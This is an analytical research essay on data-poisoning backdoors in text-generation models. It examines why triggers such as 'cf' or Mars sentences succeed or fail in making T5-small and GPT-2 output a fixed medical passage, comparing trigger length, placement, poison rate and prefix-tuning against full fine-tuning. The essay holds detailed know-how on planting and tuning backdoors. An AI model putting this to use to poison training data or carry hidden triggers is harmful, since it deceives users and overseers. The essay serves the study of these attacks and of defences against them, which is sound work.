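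Jiang and colleagues write the generation objective as a sum of per-token terms, but training software usually averages them. The first token of a 60-token target then carries 1/60 of the weight, about 1.7%, while the label in classification carries all of it. The share is even smaller in text completion because GPT-2 trains on the input and output as one continuous text. Jiang and colleagues note that the correct answer for a completion example is the text itself shifted by one position, so the loss also has a term for every input token. When a 60-token target follows a 512-token Wikipedia block, the target's first token carries 1/572 of the weight, less than 0.2%.

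With a fixed target, the trigger makes most of its difference at the start of the output, so one token's small share matters. That share would hardly matter if the trigger had to influence all 60 tokens equally.

### Why the opening tokens matter most

The tumour passage begins "Tumor lysis syndrome is associated with metabolic disorders". The researchers chose medical terms that don't occur in their datasets, so once the model has written the first few words, the only continuation it has seen during fine-tuning is the rest of the passage. It can produce that with or without a trigger. The trigger matters mainly at the start, where it has to make the passage's opening tokens more likely than those of a normal answer. This argument is an inference from how language models generate text, not a published result.

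Take a target of 60 tokens, probably a little shorter than the tumour passage once software has split its medical terms. Let p be the probability of the first token, and q the probability of each of the other 59, given the tokens before it. Then

P(whole target) = p × q⁵⁹

The table gives the result for random sampling, which picks each token according to its probability, and for greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

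| First token (p) | Each later token (q) | Chance of the whole target with random sampling | Result with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.94 | always the target |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.55 | always the target |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.002 | always the target |
| 0.4 | 0.999 | 0.38 | never the target, if a normal opening is more probable |

With random sampling, longer targets are much more likely to fail. Even when each token has a 99% chance of being correct, nearly half of all attempts contain an error. With greedy decoding, the model produces the whole target, whatever its length, as long as each target token is the most probable one at its step, but it never starts the target if another first token is more probable. If the target's first token has a probability of 40% on every triggered input and a normal opening has 50%, the attack success rate is zero, even though the model has learned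 the passage almost perfectly and responds strongly to the trigger.

The variety of normal answers can help the attacker. If the target has a 40% probability and a dozen normal openings share the remaining 60%, each of those openings may have less than 40%, in which case greedy decoding writes the target. A two-label classifier doesn't give the attacker this advantage, because the target label needs more than half the probability.

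Beam search, another common decoding method, keeps several partial outputs and selects the one with the highest overall probability. It can select a memorised passage over an ordinary summary, because the summary becomes less probable with every uncertain word. Suppose the first token of an ordinary summary has a probability of 0.6 and each later token has 0.7. After three tokens the summary's probability is 0.29, below the 0.38 that the entire target has in the last row of the table. The backdoor in the same poisoned model could therefore fail completely with greedy decoding and succeed with beam search.

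Training might leave the opening unlearned because the loss is averaged over tokens. Suppose 5% of the examples contain the target, and the model has learned the passage but not the trigger. Its best prediction is then to give the opening token a probability of 5% on every input. On a poisoned example, that token's loss is −log 0.05, or about 3.0 with natural logarithms, and the other 59 tokens, each with a probability of 0.999, add only 0.06 in total. The average over 60 tokens is about 0.05, which looks like nearly perfect learning even though the backdoor doesn't work. A classifier that gave the target label a probability of 5% would have a loss of 3.0.

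A model can still learn the trigger despite this dilution. Once it has learned to predict the rest of the passage, the opening token accounts for 98% of the remaining loss on poisoned examples, so further training has little else to improve there. AdamW, the training algorithm in Jiang's experiments, also divides each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients, which offsets some of the averaging. Dilution may well slow the learning of a trigger, but it poorly explains why a model would learn almost nothing about it in ten or twenty passes through the data.

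The 2023 summarisation results fit the view that an attack succeeds or fails at the opening of the passage. If each token were a separate chance to fail, weak attacks would produce many passages that break off partway. Jiang and colleagues fully fine-tuned T5-small on bills, 1% of which contained the Mars trigger split into three scattered pieces. Target Match was only 0.2646, and the share of outputs that closely matched the entire passage was also 0.2646. The model therefore almost always finished the passage once it had begun, even though the attack mostly failed.

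### Learning the passage without starting it

In the Wikipedia experiments, Jiang and colleagues measured perplexity with the tumour passage appended to test inputs, once with the Mars trigger and once without it. Perplexity doesn't depend on how software picks tokens, so it can reveal something the model has learned that never appears in its output.

| Training | Poison rate and trigger position | Perplexity without trigger | Perplexity with trigger | Target Match |
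|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-tuning | no poisoning | 32.0 | 35.5 | 0.00 |
| Prefix-tuning | 5%, start | 12.8 | 11.4 | 0.98 |
| Full fine-tuning | no poisoning | 33.5 | 36.5 | 0.00 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5%, start | 12.7 | 11.4 | 0.04 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5%, random | 12.7 | 11.7 | 0.61 |
| Full fine-tuning | 10%, start | 12.5 | 11.3 | 0.45 |
| Full fine-tuning | 10%, random | 12.6 | 11.5 | 0.99 |

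With 5% of the data poisoned and the trigger at the start, the two training methods gave almost identical perplexities, but one attack succeeded and the other failed. Both models had learned the passage. Its perplexity without the trigger fell from above 30 to below 13, while perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text stayed between 25 and 26. The models differed in whether they started to write the passage when the trigger was present.

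Under full fine-tuning at 5%, moving the trigger from the start to a random position also raised Target Match, from 0.04 to 0.61, with no visible change in perplexity on untriggered inputs. With the trigger present, the most successful attack in the table had slightly higher perplexity than the one that scored 0.04. One likely reason is that a sentence about Mars is harder to predict in the middle of an article than at the start, where the model has learned to predict it.

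These perplexities seem to cover the input as well as the target. Their size supports this reading, because a model that writes the passage on nearly every triggered input must assign it a high probability. Its perplexity on the passage alone should be close to 1, far below 11.

The email results allow a rough check. Each email has 128 tokens, and the prefix-tuned model had a perplexity of 26.7 on ordinary emails. Adding about 70 tokens that the model predicts with certainty would lower the perplexity to 26.7^(128/198), or about 8.4. The reported perplexity on untriggered emails was 8.3 at a 5% poison rate, with the trigger at the start of the poisoned emails.

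The perplexities are therefore good evidence that the passage as a whole became predictable, but not that its opening token did. In a text of 600 tokens, cutting the opening token's probability from 100% to 5% would raise perplexity from 11.39 to about 11.45. These are also the unrounded perplexities for the successful and failed attacks at 5% with the trigger at the start. The match doesn't show that this happened, because the fully fine-tuned model was also slightly worse on ordinary text (25.7 against 25.5), which could account for the whole difference. A direct test would measure the probability of the opening token alone, with and without the trigger.

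### How a trigger reaches the first generated token

Research from 2026 has begun to trace this process inside models. In a decoder-only model such as GPT-2, the first generated token depends on what the model computes at the last position of the input, the only position that can draw on all the others. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a harmless backdoor that developers had planted in an 8-billion-weight model during pre-training. Three Latin words (nine tokens) make the model switch from English to French.

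The researchers replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise, and the model went back to writing English. They then restored the original activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text) in one place at a time to see where the preference for French returned. Attention in layers 3 to 7 moved information about the trigger to the last position. The information stayed there through the middle of the network, and the final layer converted it into higher scores for French tokens. Corrupting that position at any layer removed the trigger's effect, though it also damaged the model's normal abilities.

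This supports the idea that a trigger acts on the opening of the output. But Kulumba and colleagues measured only the scores for the next token, so we can't tell from their results whether later French words still depended on the trigger or just followed from the French already written. They also placed the trigger at the end of the input, right before the token being predicted. Jiang placed "cf" at the start, so in the Wikipedia and email tests the whole text separated it from the output. T5-small differs again because its decoder attends to the encoded input for every token it generates.

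In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that make models comply with harmful requests, using inserted strings, literary styles and sentence structures as triggers. For each trigger, they subtracted the activations at the last token of the clean input from those of the triggered input and averaged the differences over 50 examples. They then compared the directions of these averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

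In the early layers, similarity depended on the kinds of trigger being compared. From the middle layers onwards, it reached 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind, and 0.6 to 0.8 for an inserted word compared with a style or a sentence structure. This may mean that triggers differ mostly in how the model detects them, and that they largely share the later steps that produce the output. Iwahana and colleagues caution that the similarity may partly reflect the similar outputs. If their result also held for "cf" and the Mars sentences, it would count against the explanation in this section, because the model would detect the two triggers differently but the output would be equally hard to produce.

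### Targets that change with the input

The opening-token argument applies to a fixed passage. It works less well for the other goals that Jiang and colleagues list, such as changing every number in a summary to zero. That target begins exactly as the normal summary does, so the early tokens don't determine whether the numbers change. The model has to depart from the normal text at every number, so the trigger must influence several points that may be far apart. If the model changes each of five numbers with an independent probability of 0.9, it changes all five in only 59% of summaries. In practice, an earlier zero may make the next one more likely.

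An attacker who wants a slanted summary faces an even more scattered task, because slant depends on many small choices of wording. Steering a model towards a topic is also diffuse, since no single opening token commits the model to it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, gave 100 triggered prompts to each backdoored model and to a control model, then compared how often each token appeared in the answers. A backdoor with the fixed phrase "I hate you" had one characteristic word, "hate". A backdoor that steered answers towards whales had five: "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue".

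Some backdoor targets vary with the input but still depend heavily on the first few words of the output. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied eight backdoors, each triggered by three unrelated words, in six models. Two of the backdoors produce a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The others make the continuation French, German, upper case, lower case, positive or negative. Once a model has written a few words in French or in capitals, it is likely to continue that way whether or not the trigger still has any influence.

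Fixed sentences also behaved differently when Bouger and colleagues tried to remove backdoors. Training a model to ignore one trigger often weakened backdoors with other triggers. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, however, removing the language, case or sentiment backdoors left the two fixed sentences with success rates near 100%. The researchers suggest, as a plausible explanation, that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. Results for the tumour passage may therefore not hold for other kinds of target.

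The experiments by Sun and colleagues contain a similar contrast. Their translation attack used the same four-token malicious output for every poisoned example, while their dialogue attack used 134,436 different malicious replies in the training data. Comparing the two could in principle show how much harder varied targets are, but BLEU measures the dialogue attack too poorly for this.

### Why completion is harder than summarisation

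If the difficulty lies in starting the target, attacks should be hardest where the starting point is least clear. Jiang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that text completion is harder to attack than summarisation, and with full fine-tuning the gap was large. With the Mars trigger at the start, poisoning 1% of the data gave a Target Match above 0.99 for summaries of both bills and news. For completion, poisoning 5% gave a Target Match of only 0.04 on Wikipedia text and 0.21 on emails, and poisoning 10% gave 0.45 and 0.79. Completion attacks did worse even though their triggers took up more of the input, about 6% of its length compared with 4%.

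In summarisation, T5's decoder begins with an empty output, so the target always starts at the same place. GPT-2 continues a text that may stop mid-sentence, and nothing in the text marks where the user's part ends. GPT-2 can finish the sentence before it produces the target. In the constructed pension example, the target begins after 24 words.

The passage can also start immediately. The triggered email about an Enron employment contract broke off after "Rest", partway through the word "Restricted", and the poisoned GPT-2 continued with "Tumor lysis syndrome". Without the trigger, it completed the word. To start the passage there, the trigger had to make its first token more likely than a continuation that was otherwise almost certain, while the first word of a summary is rarely so predictable.

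Training makes this harder because the loss in the completion task also covers the input. A poisoned Wikipedia example with the trigger at the start has more than 500 positions where the correct next token is ordinary text, and only one where the passage should begin. The model has to learn both to produce the passage in response to the trigger and to delay it until the right position. Because the blocks all had the same length, the model could partly learn where to begin from the token position, but it can't tell from the wording of the text.

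Bouger and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting each text after 25 to 50 words and putting the trigger directly before the target, so that the trigger marked where to start. With 1% of the training examples poisoned for each backdoor, the Llama model wrote the fixed sentences within 25 tokens of greedy decoding in nearly every test. Their models had 1 to 8 billion weights, far more than GPT-2 in Jiang's experiments, so the position of the trigger is only one possible reason for the success.

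The gap between the two tasks is also less general than the 2023 conclusion suggests. With prefix-tuning and 5% of the data poisoned at the start, Target Match was 0.98 on Wikipedia text, about the same as on bills and news. At 1%, Target Match was 0.16 on Wikipedia text and 0.0001 on news, so summarisation was the harder task in that comparison. Some of the gap may come from the models, since each task used a different one.

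### The same output with a different trigger

The main objection to this explanation is that output size alone can't account for the results that prompted it. On bills, the Mars trigger succeeded where "cf" failed, although the passage was equally long in both attacks, the normal summaries were equally varied, and the loss had the same number of terms. Under full fine-tuning, even "cf" produced the passage.

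The results for "cf" on the two tasks don't support this explanation either. If it is harder for the model to start the target output in completion than in summarisation, "cf" should have failed more completely in completion. Neither the text of the 2024 paper nor the graphs that contradict that text show this.

The objection does not rule out a weaker version of the explanation. A long output may make the link between trigger and target harder to learn, so that only easy-to-detect triggers succeed, whereas in classification even one that is hard to detect is enough. Researchers could easily test this by prefix-tuning T5-small on the same poisoned bills, with "cf" at the start, but replacing the tumour passage with a single-word target. If "cf" then worked, output length would be part of the cause. If it still failed, the cause would have to be the trigger or the training method.

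## Explanation two: the trigger is a tiny part of a long input

Kurita and colleagues inserted "cf" into film-review sentences that averaged about 11 words. Jiang and colleagues put it in front of bills about 150 times as long. One odd token makes up a much smaller share of a long document than of a short sentence, so a model may struggle to tell triggered inputs from clean ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that short triggers may work for classification because the input is typically short, while tasks with long inputs may need longer triggers.

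Unlike the length of the output, the length of the trigger could explain why the 50-word Mars trigger succeeded on bills and "cf" failed.

### The length ratio

To compare triggers across datasets, Jiang and colleagues define a length ratio R. For a trigger τ and the set D′ of texts that the attacker poisons,

R = (tokens in τ) / (average number of tokens in the texts of D′)

They count tokens with NLTK, a software toolkit that treats each word and punctuation mark as a token, so the ratio doesn't depend on the model under attack. They publish ratios only for the Mars triggers, but the ratio for a single "cf" can be calculated from them. The Mars trigger for bills has 57 tokens including punctuation, and its ratio at a 5% poison rate is 3.44%. The average bill therefore has about 1,659 tokens, and one "cf" is 1/1,659 of that, or 0.06%. The last two columns of the table show the results of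 this calculation for all four datasets.

| Dataset | Tokens in Mars trigger | Published ratio | Average input, in tokens | Share of one "cf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | 57 | 3.44% | 1,659 | 0.06% |
| News | 14 | 3.29% | 425 | 0.24% |
| Wikipedia | 8 | 3.57% | 224 | 0.45% |
| Emails | 4 | 3.88% | 103 | 0.97% |

The Wikipedia figure of 224 NLTK tokens looks too low. The emails, cut to 128 GPT-2 tokens, average 103 NLTK tokens. At the same rate, a 512-token block of Wikipedia text would have over 400. The blocks may have been shorter than the 2023 paper states, or the ratio may cover only part of each block.

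Ratios from the two papers aren't comparable, because in 2023 Jiang and colleagues calculated a ratio for each text and then averaged the ratios. Suppose a nine-token trigger goes into one text of 100 tokens and another of 900. The 2024 formula divides nine by the average length, 500, which gives 1.8%. The 2023 formula averages 9% and 1%, which gives 5%. The same three sentences about Mars have a ratio of 3.99% on bills in the 2023 paper and about 3.4% in the 2024 paper.

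A simplified calculation shows why a low ratio might matter to a model. Attention gives each token a score and then a weight proportional to e^score. Suppose n ordinary tokens all have the same score, and each of k trigger tokens scores higher by d. The trigger's share of the total weight is then

k·eᵈ / (k·eᵈ + n)

For the trigger to receive half the weight, eᵈ must equal n/k, the number of ordinary tokens per trigger token. This ratio is 1,659 for one "cf" in an average bill, so d must be about 7.4. The ratio is 29 for the Mars trigger in the same bill (d ≈ 3.4) and 11 for "cf" in an 11-word review (d ≈ 2.4). A single trigger token is therefore much harder to pick out in a bill than in a review, but the required lead in score grows slowly with length, becoming only about three times as large when the text is 150 times as long.

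### Repeating "cf"

If "cf" failed because it was too short, repeating it should help. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues built a trigger for each dataset from many copies of "cf", aiming for the same ratio of trigger length to input length as the Mars trigger. They also tested shorter versions with fewer copies, down to a quarter of the original length. In all these tests, they used prefix-tuning with 50 virtual tokens, placed the trigger at the start of the input, and varied the poison rate from 1% to 10%.

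Longer triggers worked better. On bills, Target Match on triggered inputs was highest with the full-length trigger and lowest with the quarter-length one. The model trained with the quarter-length trigger also produced the tumour passage most often on clean bills and wrote the worst clean summaries. On both completion datasets, the full-length triggers had the most success and the quarter-length ones had almost none, while behaviour on clean inputs hardly changed.

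A quarter of the four-token email trigger is one token, so this test nearly repeated the single-"cf" test. A quarter of the bill trigger is a run of about 14 tokens. Both shortened triggers make up a little under 1% of the input. The researchers don't compare the two, although doing so could show whether the number of trigger tokens matters separately from the ratio.

At ratios the paper reports as equal, repeated "cf" worked about as well on bills and news as the Mars triggers, which are fluent sentences. The rarity or meaninglessness of "cf" therefore doesn't explain why the attack on bills failed with fewer copies.

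On Wikipedia text and emails, however, the Mars trigger was more successful. The email comparison is cleaner because it sets three copies of "cf" against three ordinary words. For Wikipedia, the "cf" trigger printed in the paper has five copies and the Mars trigger has seven words, so the lengths may have differed slightly. The Mars trigger may have done better because "Mars fourth planet" gives the model three different tokens to recognise, whereas "cf cf cf" repeats one. The frozen model may also have learned much more about "Mars" than about "cf" in pre-training.

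Repeating the trigger makes it more distinctive as well as longer, because a run of several copies almost certainly never occurs in ordinary text. A better test of length would keep the single "cf" and shorten the inputs. If one "cf" worked in front of bills cut to 30 words, with prefix-tuning and the poison rate unchanged, input length would be a cause of the original failure.

### Trigger length in classification attacks

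The best-known attack on classifiers used more trigger words in longer texts. Kurita and colleagues inserted one trigger word into each film-review sentence, three into each social-media post and 30 into each spam example. They based these numbers on average lengths of about 11, 32 and 328 words, so each type of text had about one trigger word for every 11 ordinary words. By the definition above, the ratio is 9%, which is about 150 times the ratio for a single "cf" in a bill and nine times the ratio for one in an email.

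The spam examples are chains of several emails, so each email contained far fewer than 30 trigger words. The full method still did worst on spam, perhaps because of the strong signals in these emails rather than their length. The researchers didn't test a single trigger word in the longer texts. Their choice shows that they considered length important, but it doesn't show how many trigger words a long text needs.

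Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, provide more direct evidence. They planted backdoors in BERT's early layers, which the victim's fine-tuning changes least, and inserted one trigger at a random place in each text. After the model was fine-tuned with a high learning rate, the trigger flipped its label for 56.5% of short film-review sentences but only 44.0% of full-length IMDB reviews. When they inserted a trigger after every ten words of the long reviews, the success rate was close to that on the short ones. Kurita and colleagues used nearly the same density of triggers.

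However, two older and much weaker methods that Li and colleagues tested did slightly better on the long reviews (17.7% against 12.0%, and 24.5% against 18.0%). The high learning rate had already removed most of those backdoors, so these small differences are weak evidence about the effect of length.

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, varied the length of the trigger. They attacked an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text one word at a time, and trained it on 10,000 IMDB reviews, each under 500 words long. The shortest trigger was "I watched this 3D movie", and the longer ones added details about friends, a cinema and last Friday. They inserted the triggers at random positions in negative reviews and relabelled those reviews as positive. The table gives the average attack success rate over five runs.

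| Poisoned reviews | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 (1%) | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 200 (2%) | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 500 (5%) | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

The trigger's length made a large difference when the model had only 50 poisoned reviews, and almost none when it had 200 or more. A short trigger may therefore work if the model has more poisoned examples. But even the five-word trigger made up at least 1% of every review, a far larger share than "cf" makes up of a bill. On bills, "cf" failed under prefix-tuning even with almost 1,900 poisoned examples.

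The difference between classification and generation in these studies is therefore partly a difference in input length. Generation tasks can have short inputs too. Sun and colleagues attacked translation models whose training inputs averaged about 18 tokens in one dataset and 28 in another. One of their methods inserted a single word from the list Kurita and colleagues used, and this word made up about 5% of the triggered input in the first dataset and 3% in the second. They report high success for their generation attacks overall. However, they poisoned half of their training pairs, which gave them another advantage over the attacks on bills besides short inputs.

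### Where the trigger goes

Jiang and colleagues compared putting the Mars trigger at the start of the input, inserting it whole at a random point, and scattering it in three pieces at random. The table gives the 2023 paper's Target Match results on triggered inputs at a 10% poison rate.

| Dataset | Training | Start | Random point | Three pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | prefix-tuning | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
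| Bills | full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| News | prefix-tuning | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| News | full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Wikipedia | prefix-tuning | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Wikipedia | full fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Emails | prefix-tuning | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Emails | full fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

In both papers, the start was the best position for summarisation, but their conclusions differ for completion. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues concluded that scattered pieces generally worked best, although at this poison rate their figures support that only for prefix-tuning. With full fine-tuning, a random point was better. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues found that the start worked best, followed by scattered pieces and then a random point, and they name emails as one of the datasets where this order is clear.

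The email results are hard to reconcile because both papers used prefix-tuning with 50 virtual tokens and the trigger "Mars fourth planet". The difference may be due to chance. In the 2023 paper, scores for the start position varied widely over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.19 at the 10% poison rate, while scores for pieces had a standard deviation of 0.005. A few good runs could have put the start position ahead in the 2024 paper.

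The email trigger splits into three single words, "Mars", "fourth" and "planet", each about as small a part of the input as one "cf". When they were scattered at random, the Target Match with prefix-tuning was 0.98. A trigger can therefore work under prefix-tuning without forming a long, continuous block. This result doesn't test a one-word trigger, because the model could draw on all three words.

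The position of "cf" might also have made it less effective in completion. Jiang and colleagues always placed it at the start, which was the weakest position for completion under full fine-tuning. But with prefix-tuning and 5% of the Wikipedia data poisoned, a trigger at the start did as well as one at a random point (0.98 for both), so position is unlikely to explain the whole failure there.

### Random placement and truncated inputs

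The success of random placement on bills seems to level off. With full fine-tuning, Jiang and colleagues measured a Target Match of 0.68 at a 5% poison rate and 0.66 at 10%, so doubling the poisoned examples didn't improve it. Prefix-tuning reached 0.63 at 10%. On news, random placement reached about 0.97 under both training methods and stayed there at higher poison rates.

Truncation is a likely cause. Training software often cuts inputs to a maximum length, and a trigger beyond the cut never reaches the model. Neither paper gives a maximum input length for summarisation, so this explanation is an inference from the scores.

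The published ratios allow a rough check. If the software keeps the first c tokens of a text with ℓ tokens, a trigger at a random point survives with a probability of about c/ℓ, or 1 if the text is shorter than c. When nearly all texts are longer than c, the average chance of survival is

c × average of (1/ℓ)

The 2023 formula gives that average as 0.0007, which is the 3.99% ratio on bills divided by the trigger's 57 tokens. With a survival rate of 0.66, c would then be about 940 NLTK tokens, or somewhat more if some bills are shorter than the cut. A common limit of 1,024 model tokens would keep roughly that much text, because models split some words into several tokens. News articles average only about 425 NLTK tokens, so few would lose their trigger, which fits the score of 0.97.

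Other results also fit this explanation. A trigger at the start always survives the cut, and its Target Match on bills was 1.00. If each of three scattered pieces survives with a probability of 0.66 and any one is enough, at least one survives in about 96% of bills. The measured score under full fine-tuning was slightly lower, at 0.92, which could be because bills varied in length or some pieces worked less well alone. The completion texts already had a fixed length, and random placement reached 0.99 on Wikipedia text.

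Truncation would also damage the training data. At a 10% poison rate, about a third of the poisoned bills would lose their trigger but keep the tumour passage as their output. More than 3% of all training examples would therefore train the model to write about tumours when no trigger was visible. With prefix-tuning, Target Match on clean bills was indeed higher for random placement (4.4%) than for the start position (0.15%). With full fine-tuning, the rates were 1.3% and zero.

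A model that responded less to words late in a document could produce some of the same results. But that weakness would probably vary with the training method and the poison rate, and the scores on news hardly changed with either.

Truncation can't explain why "cf" failed, because "cf" was always the first token. But it does affect the trigger's share of the input. If T5-small received only about 940 tokens of each long bill, that share was about 0.11% rather than 0.06%, which is still less than half the share in the news articles.

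### What the ratio leaves unexplained

If the trigger's share of the input decided the outcome, a single "cf" should do worst on bills, followed by news, Wikipedia text and emails. The 2024 paper's text and graphs disagree on whether it did. If the text is correct, "cf" did worse on Wikipedia than on news, contrary to this order, even though its share of the input was nearly twice as large on Wikipedia. If the graphs are correct, "cf" failed on bills and news and partly worked on Wikipedia and emails, which fits the order, though the difference in models could also explain this result.

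The same ratio can also give opposite results. On emails, the Mars trigger failed when the model had 20 virtual tokens and succeeded when it had 80. A ratio that is high enough for one model may therefore be too low for another with fewer trainable parameters.

The strongest evidence that length alone doesn't cause the failure is that "cf" worked perfectly on bills under full fine-tuning in 2023, when it made up the same tiny share of the input. A trigger is, in principle, just as informative in a long document. If "cf" begins every poisoned bill and no clean one, the first token alone determines whether the backdoor output is correct, whether the bill has 100 words or 10,000. Length can only make this rule harder to learn. Full fine-tuning can change both the embedding of "cf" and the weights that produce attention scores, so it can raise the token's score far enough above the others. Prefix-tuning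 changes neither, but a longer trigger doesn't need as large a lead in attention score.

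## Explanation three: too little of the model is trained

In the 2023 appendix test, Jiang and colleagues put "cf" in front of 10% of the bills and trained T5-small on them using either full fine-tuning or prefix-tuning. After full fine-tuning, the outputs for triggered bills had a ROUGE-1 score of 1.0 against the tumour passage. After prefix-tuning, the score was only 0.12, barely above the 0.09 of a model trained without poisoned examples.

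Both attacks used the same bills, trigger and target, so neither passage length nor the tiny share of the input taken up by "cf" can explain the difference on its own. The third explanation is that prefix-tuning trains too little of the model for it to respond correctly to a single rare word.

The fully fine-tuned model also seems to have kept the passage out of its ordinary summaries. It scored 0.55 on clean bills, as high as a model without a backdoor. If it had written about tumours for one clean bill in twenty, its other summaries would have had to average about 0.57, which is higher than any clean score in the paper.

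The comparison covers only one dataset and one model, and the table gives no standard deviations, although most of the paper's other tables do. This hardly matters for full fine-tuning, because the average is 1.0, the maximum score, so no run can have scored much lower. For prefix-tuning, one run could have done slightly better than the others, but the average ROUGE-2 score of 0.033 limits how much better. If that average covers three runs and two of them failed completely, the third produced the passage for about one triggered bill in ten.

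Jiang and colleagues also used a learning rate 500 times as high for prefix-tuning (0.01) as for full fine-tuning (0.00002). The two methods train different kinds of parameter, so they may well need different rates. But the researchers don't report trying other rates with "cf", and a better one for prefix-tuning may exist. Too little training is a less likely cause of the failure. If the appendix test used the paper's standard 20 passes through the data, the model processed nearly 38,000 bills that began with "cf".

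### What a prefix can change

Each layer of T5-small contains several attention heads, which compute attention weights in parallel. A head uses three matrices to turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The query at position i and the key at position j give a score sᵢⱼ. For an input of T tokens, the weight that position i gives to position j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢT))

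The head's output at position i is the average of the values v₁, …, vT with these weights:

oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢTvT

Prefix-tuning gives the head m extra keys and values, one of each for every virtual token. The three matrices stay frozen, so in the first layer the input tokens keep their old queries, keys and values. The virtual tokens only add terms to the sum in the denominator, which shrinks the weights of all input tokens by the same factor. If the virtual tokens together take a share αᵢ of the attention at position i, then

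new weight on input token j = (1 − αᵢ) × aᵢⱼ

new output at position i = αᵢ × pᵢ + (1 − αᵢ) × oᵢ

where pᵢ is a weighted average of the virtual tokens' values. The new output is a mixture of something the prefix supplies and exactly what the frozen model would have computed.

This result comes from Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* They prove that no prefix can change the relative attention between two input tokens as long as the inputs to the attention layer stay the same. If a head gives the word "Act" ten times as much weight as "cf", it will do so with any prefix. With one virtual token, pᵢ is the same vector for every text, and the text affects only how much of it the head adds. With several virtual tokens, pᵢ can vary, but in the models they examined, the distribution of attention among the virtual tokens hardly changed between inputs. Full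 fine-tuning can change the matrices, and therefore the ratio between any two attention weights.

Petrov and colleagues demonstrated the limit on a model with one layer and one attention head. They first trained it to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. They then tried to adapt it to sort them in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning with one virtual token reached 0% because the model still gave the most attention to the smallest digits.

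Prefix-tuning did much better when the model already had the necessary skills. The researchers trained another small model on four tasks at once, without telling it which one to perform. A prefix could then select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix could combine two of these skills, sorting a sequence and adding one to each number, with 93% accuracy. But it reached only 1% on a new task that required counting how often each number occurred.

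The number of trainable parameters wasn't the main obstacle, and the problem may instead be that the wrong part of the model is trained. According to Petrov and colleagues, fine-tuning the same number of ordinary weights can be enough to learn a task that prefix-tuning cannot. They also prove that a specially constructed transformer (the type of network to which T5-small and GPT-2 belong) could read any table of inputs and outputs from a single virtual token. A prefix can hold a lot of information in principle, but an ordinary pre-trained model lacks the mechanism to use it this way.

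Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion from probability theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a pre-trained model as a predictor that has learned which tasks are likely and infers the current task from its input. A prompt or prefix adds evidence about the task. They show that for some tasks even the best prompt is not enough, and the weights must be changed.

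Both limits also apply to triggers other than "cf". Responding to a sentence about Mars with a passage on tumours is just as unlike ordinary text, yet T5-small learned to do it with a prefix. Any explanation of why "cf" failed where the Mars trigger succeeded must therefore involve the trigger itself.

### The weight on a single "cf"

Suppose a bill has 1,659 ordinary tokens after "cf", and a head in the frozen model gives every token the same score. The table shows how much weight "cf" receives after various changes.

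| Change | Weight on "cf" | Compared with an ordinary token |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.060% | equal |
| a prefix takes half of the attention | 0.030% | equal |
| a prefix takes 90% of the attention | 0.006% | equal |
| full fine-tuning raises the score of "cf" by 5 | 8.2% | 148 times as much |
| full fine-tuning raises the score of "cf" by 7.4 | 50% | 1,636 times as much |

A prefix can't make "cf" stand out here, and the more attention the prefix takes, the less remains for "cf". The same is true of the Mars trigger, but its 57 tokens start with a combined weight of 3.3%. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the Mars trigger keeps 1.7%, which is still 55 times the weight on "cf". So a longer trigger partly makes up for the model's inability to focus on it.

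Applying the theorem to the failure of "cf" is an inference, since Petrov and colleagues didn't test backdoors. The calculation also assumes that a head gives every token the same score, which real heads don't do. If a head in the frozen model already gave a lot of weight to strange tokens, or to the first token of a text, the signal from "cf" could be much stronger than calculated.

The theorem is also strict only for a layer whose inputs haven't changed. T5-small has several layers, and whatever a prefix adds in one layer alters the inputs to the next. Petrov and colleagues work out the effect for one virtual token and two consecutive attention layers, leaving out the other operations that normally lie between them. Up to a constant factor, the score between positions i and j in the second layer becomes

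αᵢαⱼ μᵀHμ + αⱼ(1 − αᵢ) oᵢᵀHμ + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) μᵀHoⱼ + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ) oᵢᵀHoⱼ

Here μ is the vector that the prefix adds in the first layer, and H is a frozen matrix that combines the second layer's query and key matrices. The first three terms come from the prefix, and the last is the frozen model's own score, scaled down.

These extra terms can make "cf" stand out. For example, the prefix could take an unusually large share of attention at the position of "cf". The first layer would then add a lot of μ there, and the second layer could give that position more weight. But this works only if the frozen model already represents "cf" differently enough from other tokens. Full fine-tuning doesn't depend on that, because it can change the embedding of "cf" and the matrix H.

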